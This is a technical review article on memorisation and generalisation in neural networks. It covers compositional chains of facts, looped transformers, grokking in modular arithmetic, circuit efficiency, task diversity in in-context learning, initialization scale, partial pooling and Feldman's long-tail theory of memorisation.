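Suppose dark colours absorb heat, so a toy's colour affects its drying time directly as well as through the varnish. The workshop can then no longer use blue oak to predict how long red pine will take to dry, even if the two get the same varnish. Only a pair with the same varnish and colour, such as red beech, is a safe substitute. Chang and colleagues call this problem *path ambiguity*.

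It removes most of the evidence. With 50 symbols, a pair shares its hidden result with 34 other pairs on average, but fewer than one of those also shares its x2. Transformers accordingly failed to generalise fully in the usual training time, even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible chains. A network with 1.5 billion parameters did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way.

One transformer reached 96% accuracy on unseen chains after 36,000 passes through the data. Its vectors still grouped pairs by both their hidden result and x2, rather than by the hidden result alone, which amounts to learning each varnish's effect separately for every colour.

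One possible remedy is to train the network to write out the intermediate result before the answer, as language models do when they reason step by step. For ordinary three-step chains, this lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the vocabulary multiplied the data needed by about 3.4 instead of 6. Chains of two, three and five steps then had nearly the same exponent, probably because the network could learn each step as a separate short task.

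Writing out the step helped less when an input acted along two paths. Accuracy improved but remained imperfect under conditions that were sufficient for ordinary chains, and the vectors still depended partly on x2. If drying time depends on colour as well as varnish, knowing the varnish isn't enough to determine it. The second step now has three inputs, and an arbitrary table with three inputs has as many cells as the whole task. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the task, and any learner that has to fill in that table from examples would face it.

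### Facts that never appear in a chain

In a harder test, the network must chain facts that it has only seen individually. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used pairs of facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", from which a network should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 individual facts, as well as many two-fact chains built from only 95% of those facts.

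The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 optimisation steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of the unseen chains whose facts had appeared in other chains. After about 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them, a delay known as grokking. On chains of facts that had only appeared alone, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

To find out why, the researchers replaced internal vectors with vectors from altered questions and recorded which replacements changed the answer. In their eight-layer network, the lower layers retrieved the first fact and produced "Michelle". The upper layers then used "Michelle" to retrieve the second fact. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so the upper layers need their own copy of every fact that comes second in a chain. They learned only the facts that came second in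 some training chain. When a question needed any other fact second, the network still found the intermediate entity, but its upper layers had no copy of that fact to retrieve. The network without shared weights failed Gary Marcus's copying test for a similar reason.

A task that doesn't need a second copy should not have this problem. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on one such task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. The lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel from the same store, and the upper layers compared them. After long training, the transformer also correctly compared entities whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison.

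In a harder version, the training data omitted some entities' ages and included only a sample of comparisons between those entities and others. The network still compared two such entities correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Its weights encoded most of the missing ages, because many comparisons together narrow down each one.

The researchers also made the last four layers of the network use the same weights as the first four, which gave the upper layers access to every fact the lower ones stored. With this change, the network did learn to chain facts that had only appeared alone, though much later than it learned to make new chains from the other facts.

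Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, extended this idea by running the same four layers several times in a row. With one pass through the layers, the network never learned to chain the isolated facts. With two passes it learned after about 7,000 epochs (each covering the full training data once), and with four after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, stayed at zero accuracy on these chains. The looped network first memorised its training chains, then learned to answer new chains of facts it had seen in other chains, and finally chains of the isolated facts.

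Looping also let networks answer longer chains than those they were trained on. The team trained networks on chains of up to 12 steps, then ran the loop more times when testing them. Networks trained with eight passes could answer chains of up to 19 steps, and those trained with six passes up to 14. But too many passes made the answers worse. As passes were added, the correct answer's lead over the strongest alternative peaked and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains.

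Sharing weights between passes doesn't guarantee that a transformer will answer new chains correctly. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a looped transformer fitted all its training chains but still combined facts imperfectly, especially outside the training distribution. A possible reason is that the second pass receives "Michelle" as an internal vector, which may differ from the vector the network uses when the name appears in a question. If the vectors differ, the same weights can respond differently to them.

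Another approach keeps the ordinary transformer and changes the training data. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed the network every fact a second time, with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position of the second fact in a chain. On a smaller set of 200 entities, accuracy on chains of isolated facts rose from near zero to 100%, though training included no such chains.

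The method failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the shifted position, so the network seems to need both kinds of fact there to treat them alike. It also failed when the researchers removed all chains from training. With 2,000 entities, accuracy rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended.

An ordinary transformer can therefore store the second copy if the data include it in the right place, while a looped network doesn't need the copy. This difference probably grows with the length of the chain, since an ordinary transformer would seem to need data that show every fact in every position where a chain might use it.

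### New sequences of known functions

In the tasks so far, the steps always come in the same order and only their inputs change. A program can also apply familiar functions in a new order. Researchers often test whether a network can handle this by training it on some sequences of functions and testing it on others. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that many apparent successes here come from sequences that are new only in form.

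Different sequences of steps can give the same outputs, which the paper calls *composition equivalence*. For example, adding a step that does nothing changes the sequence but not its outputs. Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter also gives the same result as doing the two steps in the opposite order. Unlike functional equivalence, which concerns parts of an input, composition equivalence concerns whole sequences of steps.

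The cleanest experiment used six random letter substitutions, such as one that turns every a into q and every b into f. No two sequences of substitutions gave the same outputs. Small transformers trained to give only the final answer scored 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six. When the researchers padded the sequences with steps that do nothing, accuracy became nearly perfect. A held-out sequence then usually had equivalents in training that differed only in where those added steps appeared. The transformers needed to train on about four or five equivalent sequences before they reliably answered the rest.

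The training data could supply the answers for most unseen two-step sequences through swaps of the kind Chang and colleagues describe, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain the zeros. Suppose one substitution turns g into m and another turns c into m. Both chains end in the same letter whichever substitution comes next, and several training sequences show this.

The length of training may be part of the explanation. Pruthi and colleagues trained for 100 to 200 epochs, until the training error levelled off. The transformers studied by Wang and colleagues began to chain facts reliably only long after that point. The zeros came from ordinary training, and longer training might have changed them.

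A second set of tasks used six more realistic string functions, including sorting, extracting vowels and joining two strings. Here equivalence is a matter of degree, because two sequences may agree on some strings and not on others. The researchers linked any two sequences that agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and treated each connected group as one class. They then varied how many of the test sequences had a member of their class in training. An appendix to the paper gives these accuracies for six-step sequences:

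| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Having an equivalent in training wasn't enough by itself. If it had given a test sequence a 78% chance of success, accuracy would have been about 39% when half of the test sequences had one, but it was only 10%. This was partly because small classes provided too few examples.

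The result also depends heavily on the 1% threshold. When the researchers linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy with no shared classes was 84%. They attribute this to weaker equivalences that the stricter rule left in the training data, which is plausible because a test sequence might agree with different training sequences on different inputs. But the 84% accuracy also means that the networks could answer many sequences that had no near-identical counterpart in training.

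The low threshold also merges the sequences into a few large classes, whose members tend to end in the same functions. Holding out a whole class can therefore remove certain endings from training, which may account for some of the drop to 0.4%. The letter substitutions are stronger evidence because they don't have this problem.

### Functions in unfamiliar positions

Pruthi and colleagues studied the effect of such gaps separately. They use *module coverage* to mean how closely the positions and neighbours of each function in the test match those in training. A function may be common in training but rarely come first or follow a particular other function.

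The researchers gradually skewed training towards some functions in each position and the test towards the others. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew. Skewing the samples also reduced the number of different sequences in training, from 360 to 50 at the extreme. When the researchers held that number constant, accuracy on the string functions still fell, but by less.

This affected both the networks that wrote out every intermediate result and those that gave only the final answer. The step-by-step networks were nearly perfect on unseen sequences of the length they had trained on, even for the letter substitutions on which the other networks scored zero. They did much worse on lengths far from those in training, where padding with empty steps also moved the functions into unfamiliar positions. Encoding positions relative to each other instead of as fixed places made these networks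 less sensitive to the mismatch.

Equivalent sequences caused another problem for the step-by-step networks. On the string functions, they often wrote wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer. On the letter substitutions, which offer no such shortcut, the steps and the final answer were right equally often. A correct final answer therefore does not prove that the network used the steps it wrote.

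To test a larger model on real programs, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to predict the output of code from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. They chose nine programming problems with six solutions each. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, often in different ways. In one condition, the training data included four of the six solutions to every problem. In the others, it included four solutions to five of the problems, or to none. The total number of training examples was the same in every condition.

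Fine-tuning raised accuracy substantially when the training data included other solutions to the tested problems, but only a little when it didn't. Replacing the functions' names with random strings didn't change this pattern, so the model wasn't simply linking names to outputs. Accuracy on a few functions improved even without equivalent solutions in training, perhaps because the training data included similar functions under other names.

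Nine problems are a small sample, and solutions to the same problem may share code as well as an overall function. The researchers also couldn't control the order or position of the steps in real programs, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

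## What decides whether training ends in a shared rule or a lookup table?

Wang and colleagues' transformer fitted the chains of facts in its training data long before it could answer new ones, so a good fit doesn't determine whether a network ends up with a shared rule or a lookup table. The outcome also depends on how quickly the network can learn each solution, how large the weights for each must be, how varied the training tasks are, and how large the network and its starting weights are.

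### Why shared signals come first

In a *deep linear network*, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The network can compute only what a single table of weights could, however many layers it has, but the extra layers change the order in which it learns.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, worked out this order by splitting the relation between training inputs and outputs into *modes*. Each mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, like a term of a low-rank table, and has a strength ŝ (its singular value). If s is the strength that a two-layer network has learned so far, then s grows at the rate

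2 × s × (ŝ − s)

in suitable units of time. The bracket is the error that remains. The factor s appears because the correction to each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, so small weights receive small corrections. Each mode therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. Starting from a small value ε, it reaches half its full strength at

t = ln(ŝ/ε − 1) / (2ŝ)

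Doubling a mode's strength thus roughly halves the time the network needs to learn it.

Suppose there are 100 training cases with completely unrelated inputs, and every output has size 1. If all the cases have the same output, their signals add up to one mode of strength √100 = 10. If each case has its own unrelated output, there are 100 modes of strength 1. The total squared strength is 100 either way. With ε = 0.01, the network learns half of the shared signal by t = 0.35, but takes until t = 2.30, almost seven times as long, to learn half of each separate signal. In a single-layer linear network, the growth rate lacks the factor s, so all the modes would close the same fraction of their gap in the same time.

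This explains why networks fit real labels faster than random ones, which spread the same total signal over many weak modes. Noise also consists of many weak modes, so the network learns the strong shared signals first. Error on new cases falls during that stage and rises once the network starts to learn the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli found that the lowest error reached during training depends mainly on the task and hardly at all on the network's size.

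A shared signal can also be too weak to learn. In the paper's units, with half as many outputs as inputs, a signal weaker than 0.84 is lost among noise modes with strengths up to 1.71. Training on a second task that relies on similar input patterns can make such a signal learnable.

The formula assumes that the network's initial weights point along the modes of the data. Networks with random initial weights learned slightly later but reached almost the same lowest error. Nonlinear networks went through similar stages, though they began to fit the noise sooner.

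Lampinen's later essay, *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, extends the argument to networks in general. A solution that serves many cases receives more frequent and more consistent updates than one that serves a single case, so the network tends to learn it first. But with enough time, even the linear network fits all the noise. Some rules also give training no strong signal to start from.

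### A rule that arrives late

Modular addition is such a case. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The full table of answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. Knowing only one of the numbers gives no information about the answer, because each of the 113 possible answers results from exactly one value of the other number. The inputs therefore have no separate effects that a learner could learn before their interaction.

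In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,830. The model soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, another example of grokking.

The team then worked out the rule from the network's weights. The network places each number on a circle, at the angle w × a for the first number and w × b for the second, and stores the cosine and sine of each angle. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how often the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network then combines the cosines and sines using

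cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and a matching formula for the sine. This adds the two angles, and a full turn of the circle takes care of the remainder. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With one value of k, the correct answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

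Every training pair helps set the same positions on the circles, so the rule covers pairs the network has never seen. To check that the network relied on this rule, the researchers removed parts of its output. Removing any one of the five values of k made the error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70%.

They also used the rule to look for signs of progress before accuracy improved. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs, then built the circles gradually until about epoch 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, while the network was losing the memorised answers. The improvement looked sudden because those answers had been hiding the effect of a rule the network had already learned.

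Related work has found the same approach in other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer multiplies by first converting the problem into addition. When only remainders count, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found circular features in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different internal mechanisms for the same sums.

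### What a table costs and what a rule costs

Nanda and colleagues trained their network with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This acts as a penalty on the sum of squared weights, so even after the network has fitted every training case, training can still improve it by finding a solution with smaller weights.

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simpler task. Each input is a string of thirty 0s and 1s, and the network has to tell whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The network first memorised the 1,200 training strings using all thirty digits. Weight decay then shrank the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits until only the rule was left. The training error rose slightly just before this, because shrinking the weights made the predicted probabilities somewhat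 less accurate.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a testable theory. A network can reduce its training error by giving the correct answers higher scores, but this takes larger weights, and weight decay shrinks them. A solution is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights. When two solutions fit the data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one, even if the other was learned first.

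A lookup table grows with the data, because the network has to store each new case. A rule that already gives the right answer for a new case needs no change. The table is smaller than the rule when there are only a handful of cases, but larger beyond some *critical data size*. The memorisation leak in kernel models shrank with more data for the same reason.

Varma and colleagues tested both halves of this argument. They trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict, so the networks had to memorise them in a table. The more answers there were, the larger the weights had to be to reach the same scores. Networks that had learned the trigonometric rule needed weights of about the same size whatever the amount of data. In both cases the size varied considerably between runs, and some tables needed smaller weights than some of the rules.

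The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. The researchers trained networks on the whole table until they were perfect, then continued training them on a small part of it. If that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to near zero, although the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples. Learning speed can't explain this result, because the networks had already learned the rule. The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalises both solutions in the same way.

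Close to the critical size, the two solutions should be almost equally efficient. The team trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table), slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six ended with partial accuracy on new pairs, such as 83%. The theory allows such mixtures of the two solutions but doesn't require them.

### Objections to the efficiency account

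The theory relies on weight decay, but other researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent tends towards small weights even without weight decay, as it does in kernel models, and that weight decay only speeds up the change. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation.

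Weight decay isn't always enough to produce a shared rule. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network with 24 hidden units to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. When they applied weight decay directly to the input and output weights, the network didn't generalise, because the circular rule needs large weights in that form and weight decay no longer favoured it. The network did generalise when they split at least one of these sets of weights into a product of two smaller ones. Whether weight decay favours a rule over a table therefore depends on how the designer has arranged the weights, as well as on the task.

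The theory also does not explain why the rule takes longer to learn than the table. Some researchers think the delay occurs because the network starts out much like a kernel model and changes its representation only later.

Song and Ye (2026) studied learning speed and network size together in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*. They trained small transformers on half of all cases of modular division, and trained others on random answers to measure how long pure memorisation takes. Their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising half of all cases of division modulo 113 would take about 55,000 parameters.

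Grokking appeared once networks were large enough to memorise the data faster than they could find the rule. Networks only somewhat larger than the size at which the table first fits generalised without memorising first, because memorising was slow. By the paper's formula, a network with room for twice the data takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise it, while one with room for ten times the data takes about 37.

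Across ten moduli, the network size at which the two times became equal predicted the order in which grokking began almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But this size was typically about 48% too high, so the forecast has to be recalibrated for each setting. The formulas also predicted that no network of any size would consistently grok for moduli above about 168, because such large tables take too long to memorise. A few networks still did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

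How long grokking takes depends more on the amount of training data than on network size. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), doubling the share of the table used for training made a simple network generalise about four times faster, while doubling the network's width made it generalise only 1.2 times faster.

How quickly a network learns each solution determines whether it passes through a memorising stage, and the relative efficiency of the solutions determines whether it stays there. The experiments with shrinking data sets support the role of efficiency well, but only on arithmetic tasks where one compact rule covers every case. Varma and colleagues expect large models trained on real data to contain many mechanisms with a wide range of efficiencies, so the change from memorising to generalising would be less sharp.

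### How many different tasks the training data include

Diversity can matter separately from the number of examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed this for *in-context learning*, in which a trained model picks up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

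Suppose each supplier prices a toy by multiplying eight measurements by its own eight weights and adding up the results, with a little noise. A model sees up to 15 toys with their prices from one supplier and has to predict the price of the next toy. A memorising model would keep a list of all the suppliers in its training data, find those that best match the examples, and average their predictions. A generalising model would use ridge regression to estimate the eight weights from the examples, which would also work for new suppliers.

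The researchers trained transformers on numerical tasks of this form, each with its own set of eight weights. They varied the number of tasks but kept the total number of training sequences fixed. Up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising model and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression.

Below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training the transformer on more sequences from each task made it more like the memorising model. Above the threshold, it became more like ridge regression, even though the memorising model would have had a lower training error. With 32,768 tasks, the standard training run already included about 3,900 sequences from each, so a lack of repetition doesn't explain why the transformer didn't memorise them.

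The threshold rose only from about 16,000 tasks to about 65,000 when the number of weights per task rose from 8 to 32. The range of possible tasks grows far faster than that, so the transformer can't have been generalising just because the training tasks covered the range densely. Weight decay lowered the threshold, while making a small transformer larger raised it. We would expect both effects if the difficulty of memorising the training tasks influences whether the transformer generalises.

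Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula for this trade-off. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictions, with

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

Here N is the amount of training. The loss gap is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training tasks, and the complexity gap is how much harder it is to describe. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, then raised the result to a power β before taking the difference. The memorising predictor has to list every task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, much as Varma and colleagues' tables need larger weights to store more examples.

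Early in training, the second term dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with training, so the network may later switch to memorising. The formula gives the time of the switch as

N* = (complexity gap / (γ × loss gap))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would make the switch come four times later. Adding tasks can also narrow the loss gap, which delays the switch further.

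With only α, β and γ fitted to the data, the formula reproduced the behaviour of transformers on regression, classification and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance in their predictions on average. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula represented as a smaller penalty on complexity.

In this account, networks go from generalising to memorising, the opposite of grokking. The difference probably comes from the training error. In modular addition, the rule fits the training data as well as the lookup table does, so training favours the rule because it is simpler. In the regression task, a memorised list of the training tasks predicts those tasks better than the general method does, so continued training favours the list.

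The two groups disagree about what happens with very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. When they trained a smaller transformer for four times as long, its threshold stayed the same. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that even above the threshold the network drifts slowly towards memorising, and they show this drift in the urn task. Under their formula, the switch could come so late that no practical training run would reach it, and the two accounts would then predict nearly the same behaviour.

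The formula also applies only to tasks where two predictors explain nearly all of the behaviour, and the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer to learn.

### Larger networks and more data

Network size seems to help memorisation in these experiments. Larger networks memorised random answers faster, and wider ones needed more varied tasks before they generalised. But a larger network can also represent more complicated rules, and people usually train larger networks on more data.

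Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied families of tasks built from shared modules. They found that standard networks generalised to new combinations of modules when both the data and the network grew, provided the training tasks covered the space of combinations well enough. This condition is similar to the earlier result on connected support. The finding held across several ways of describing the task to the network. When a network succeeded, a linear readout of its hidden activity could identify the modules in each task.

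They also proved that a standard network can approximate such a family of tasks with a number of units that grows only linearly with the number of modules, even though the number of combinations can grow exponentially. A compact shared solution therefore exists, but training still has to find it.

More training data isn't always enough for a network to handle new combinations well. *-CFQ* (2020) tested networks on turning questions into database queries, with test questions that combined familiar parts in new ways. Larger training sets kept reducing errors, but the task remained difficult at every size tested.

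The kind of data can matter more than the amount. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, learned to combine two basic operations. Without two-step examples, it solved none of the two-step test tasks in 64 attempts each. With 250 such examples, it solved 33.6% of the tasks at least once.

The successes covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations, which the paper takes as evidence of real generalisation. That count alone is not conclusive, because 250 examples could include 139 different pairs. The success rate reached 69% when one particular operation came last but stayed at zero for two others, so the model hadn't learned a single rule for combining any two steps.

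### The size of the starting weights

Two networks with the same design and data can end with different solutions because their random starting weights differ in size. The formula for linear networks suggests that larger starting weights reduce the advantage of shared signals. For the 100 training cases, the network learns the shared signal nearly seven times as fast as the separate ones when it starts from ε = 0.01, but less than four times as fast when it starts from ε = 0.2.

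Large starting weights can leave random values in the final network. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) found that they harm generalisation in deep linear networks when data are limited. With limited data, training doesn't change the weights for some input directions, so those weights keep their starting values, as in Marcus's copying test.

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed a test in which a rule and a memorised pattern give different answers. Four symbols stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. Each input contains a number followed by two symbols, and the network must apply both operations in turn. The four symbols form 16 ordered pairs.

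Fourteen of these pairs followed the rule in training. The pair "subtract 2, subtract 8" was an exception, with training answers that subtracted 6 instead of 10. The reverse pair, "subtract 8, subtract 2", never appeared in training. A network that had learned the separate operations would subtract 10 for this pair, while one that had learned to ignore the order of the symbols would copy the exception and subtract 6.

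Transformers subtracted 10 when their starting weights were small and 6 when they were larger. With still larger starting weights, deep networks did badly on new numbers even when they had seen the pairs in training. GPT-2, an older language model design, also switched from subtracting 10 to subtracting 6 when given larger starting weights.

The researchers explain this by how much each solution requires the network to learn. A network that starts with small weights has to increase them during training, and four separate operations fit nearly all the data with the least learning. A network with larger starting weights can learn ten mappings, one for each pair of symbols regardless of order, and one with the largest can store each training case separately. The vectors for numbers were arranged in numerical order only in the small-weight networks.

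The researchers set the standard deviation of the starting weights to 1/d^γ for a layer with d inputs. With 400 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 20, from 0.05 to 0.0025. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also helped the networks learn the rule, within limits.

For each setting, Zhang and colleagues tried nine learning rates and reported the best accuracy for each of the two answers. Their results show which answer a given starting size can produce, but a single run with an untuned learning rate may turn out differently.

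## When should a learner memorise a rare case or an exception?

Only a combination's own data can show that it departs from what the shared effects predict. But when those data are few and noisy, the noise may look like a departure. How far a learner should trust the data depends on how noisy they are, how large departures usually are, and how often the combination will come up again.

### A compromise between the two estimates

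Statisticians often avoid the choice between a case's own average and the shared prediction by taking a weighted average of both, which they call *partial pooling*. For a toy with n timings,

estimate = w × (average of its own timings) + (1 − w) × (shared prediction)

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise in one timing, and t is the standard deviation of the true departures from the shared prediction. The expected squared error is s²/n for the toy's own average, t² for the shared prediction, and w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × t² for the weighted average. The formula gives the w that minimises the last of these.

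Suppose s is 10 minutes and t is 5:

| Timings (n) | Weight on own average (w) | Squared error, own average | Squared error, shared prediction | Squared error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 25 | 5 |

The pooled estimate has the smallest error in every row. A lookup table always uses w = 1, and an additive model always uses w = 0. For an unseen combination, n = 0, so w = 0 and the learner uses only the shared prediction.

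Pollsters use the same idea to estimate opinion in small groups. A national poll may reach only three people with a particular combination of age group, education level and region. A model predicts that group's opinion from the separate effects of age, education and region, and the three answers shift the estimate only a little because there are so few of them.

An analyst has to estimate t from the spread across all the cells. This works well if the departures are of broadly similar size, but badly for a true exception. The shared prediction for the varnished, patterned toy was 75 minutes, but it really took 40. With four timings that average 40, the formula gives 57.5 minutes. The average of four timings has a standard error of only 5 minutes, so a gap of 35 is very unlikely to be noise. An analyst who expects most departures to be small and a few to be huge should use a rule that barely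 moves the huge ones towards the shared prediction.

### Why a long tail rewards memorising

Photograph labels contain little noise, so s is small and w is close to 1 even after a single example, which favours memorising. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a good learner must also memorise examples that will probably never be useful.

He wanted to explain why image classifiers typically fit 95% to 100% of their training labels, including outliers and mistakes, even though they often get only 50% to 80% of new images right. In the standard account, fitting an outlier makes the model more complex without improving its accuracy on new images.

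Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of case, most of them rare. Pictures of birds, for example, vary by species, angle and background. He assumes that a learner can't label a kind reliably until it has seen at least one example, and that learning one example's label helps with others of its kind. With n training examples, many kinds will appear exactly once. Such a singleton may belong to a kind that makes up about 1/n of all data, in which case its label will be useful again, or to a kind so rare that it never reappears. A single example doesn't show which, so a learner has to memorise the useless singletons to benefit from the useful ones.

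His theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

The factor τ is the expected frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once in training. Feldman calculates it for a long tail with 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000 and about 17% of the examples are singletons. Kinds seen exactly once therefore make up about 0.47 × 17%, or 8%, of future cases. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that ignores the singletons and guesses gets nine tenths of these cases wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. Even the best possible learner has an error of about 15%, because it can only guess on kinds that were absent from training.

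How much error a learner adds by ignoring singletons depends on the tail of the frequency distribution. If nearly every kind has a frequency either well above or well below 1/n, τ is close to zero and ignoring singletons adds almost no error.

The same reasoning applies to a singleton whose label may be wrong, as long as the observed label is the most likely one. The benefit of memorising shrinks as the label becomes less certain. When a kind has many examples, the learner can detect a wrong label by comparing it with the others, and memorising it can only do harm.

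Feldman's argument assumes that a learner can't predict a kind it has never seen. An additive model can predict the small red star from other toys, so it doesn't need to memorise an example of it. The argument therefore applies only to cases that a learner can't predict from shared effects, and a learner that finds more shared structure has fewer such cases.

### What image networks memorise

To test the theory, Feldman gave memorisation a measurable definition. An example's score is the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on only the other examples. This differs from the sense used so far, because the score doesn't show which parameters store the label or whether those parameters are also used for other cases. A high score means only that the rest of the data didn't determine the label.

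Measuring the scores directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet).

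On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Some of the memorised images were unusual, some were ambiguous and some were mislabelled.

The theory also predicts that particular rare training images help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

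| | Digits | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images helped by only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Removing the helpful training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of 50,000, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images they had helped fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. This matches the theory's prediction that each memorised image helps only a few very similar images.

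Some of the pairs of training and test images result from how people collected the photographs. Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs were of this kind, but they make memorising look more useful than it is, especially on CIFAR-100.

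Most memorised images didn't noticeably help with anything in the test set. CIFAR-100 had 18,099 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, so at most about 6% of them appear in the pairs. On ImageNet the share is far below 1%. This fits Feldman's claim that useful and useless examples look alike to the learner, which a later review, *SoK* (2023), also stresses. But the test sets are much smaller than the training sets, so some of the other images may help with cases outside the test sets.

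Some of the later support for the theory is not independent. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) cites the finding that unusual examples have low "consistency scores", which measure how well networks predict an example they haven't trained on. Feldman and Zhang point out that this score is the second half of their measure of memorisation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a separate proof, based on information theory, that accurate learners must memorise singletons in certain tasks. It adds that nobody knows how far this result extends to more typical data.

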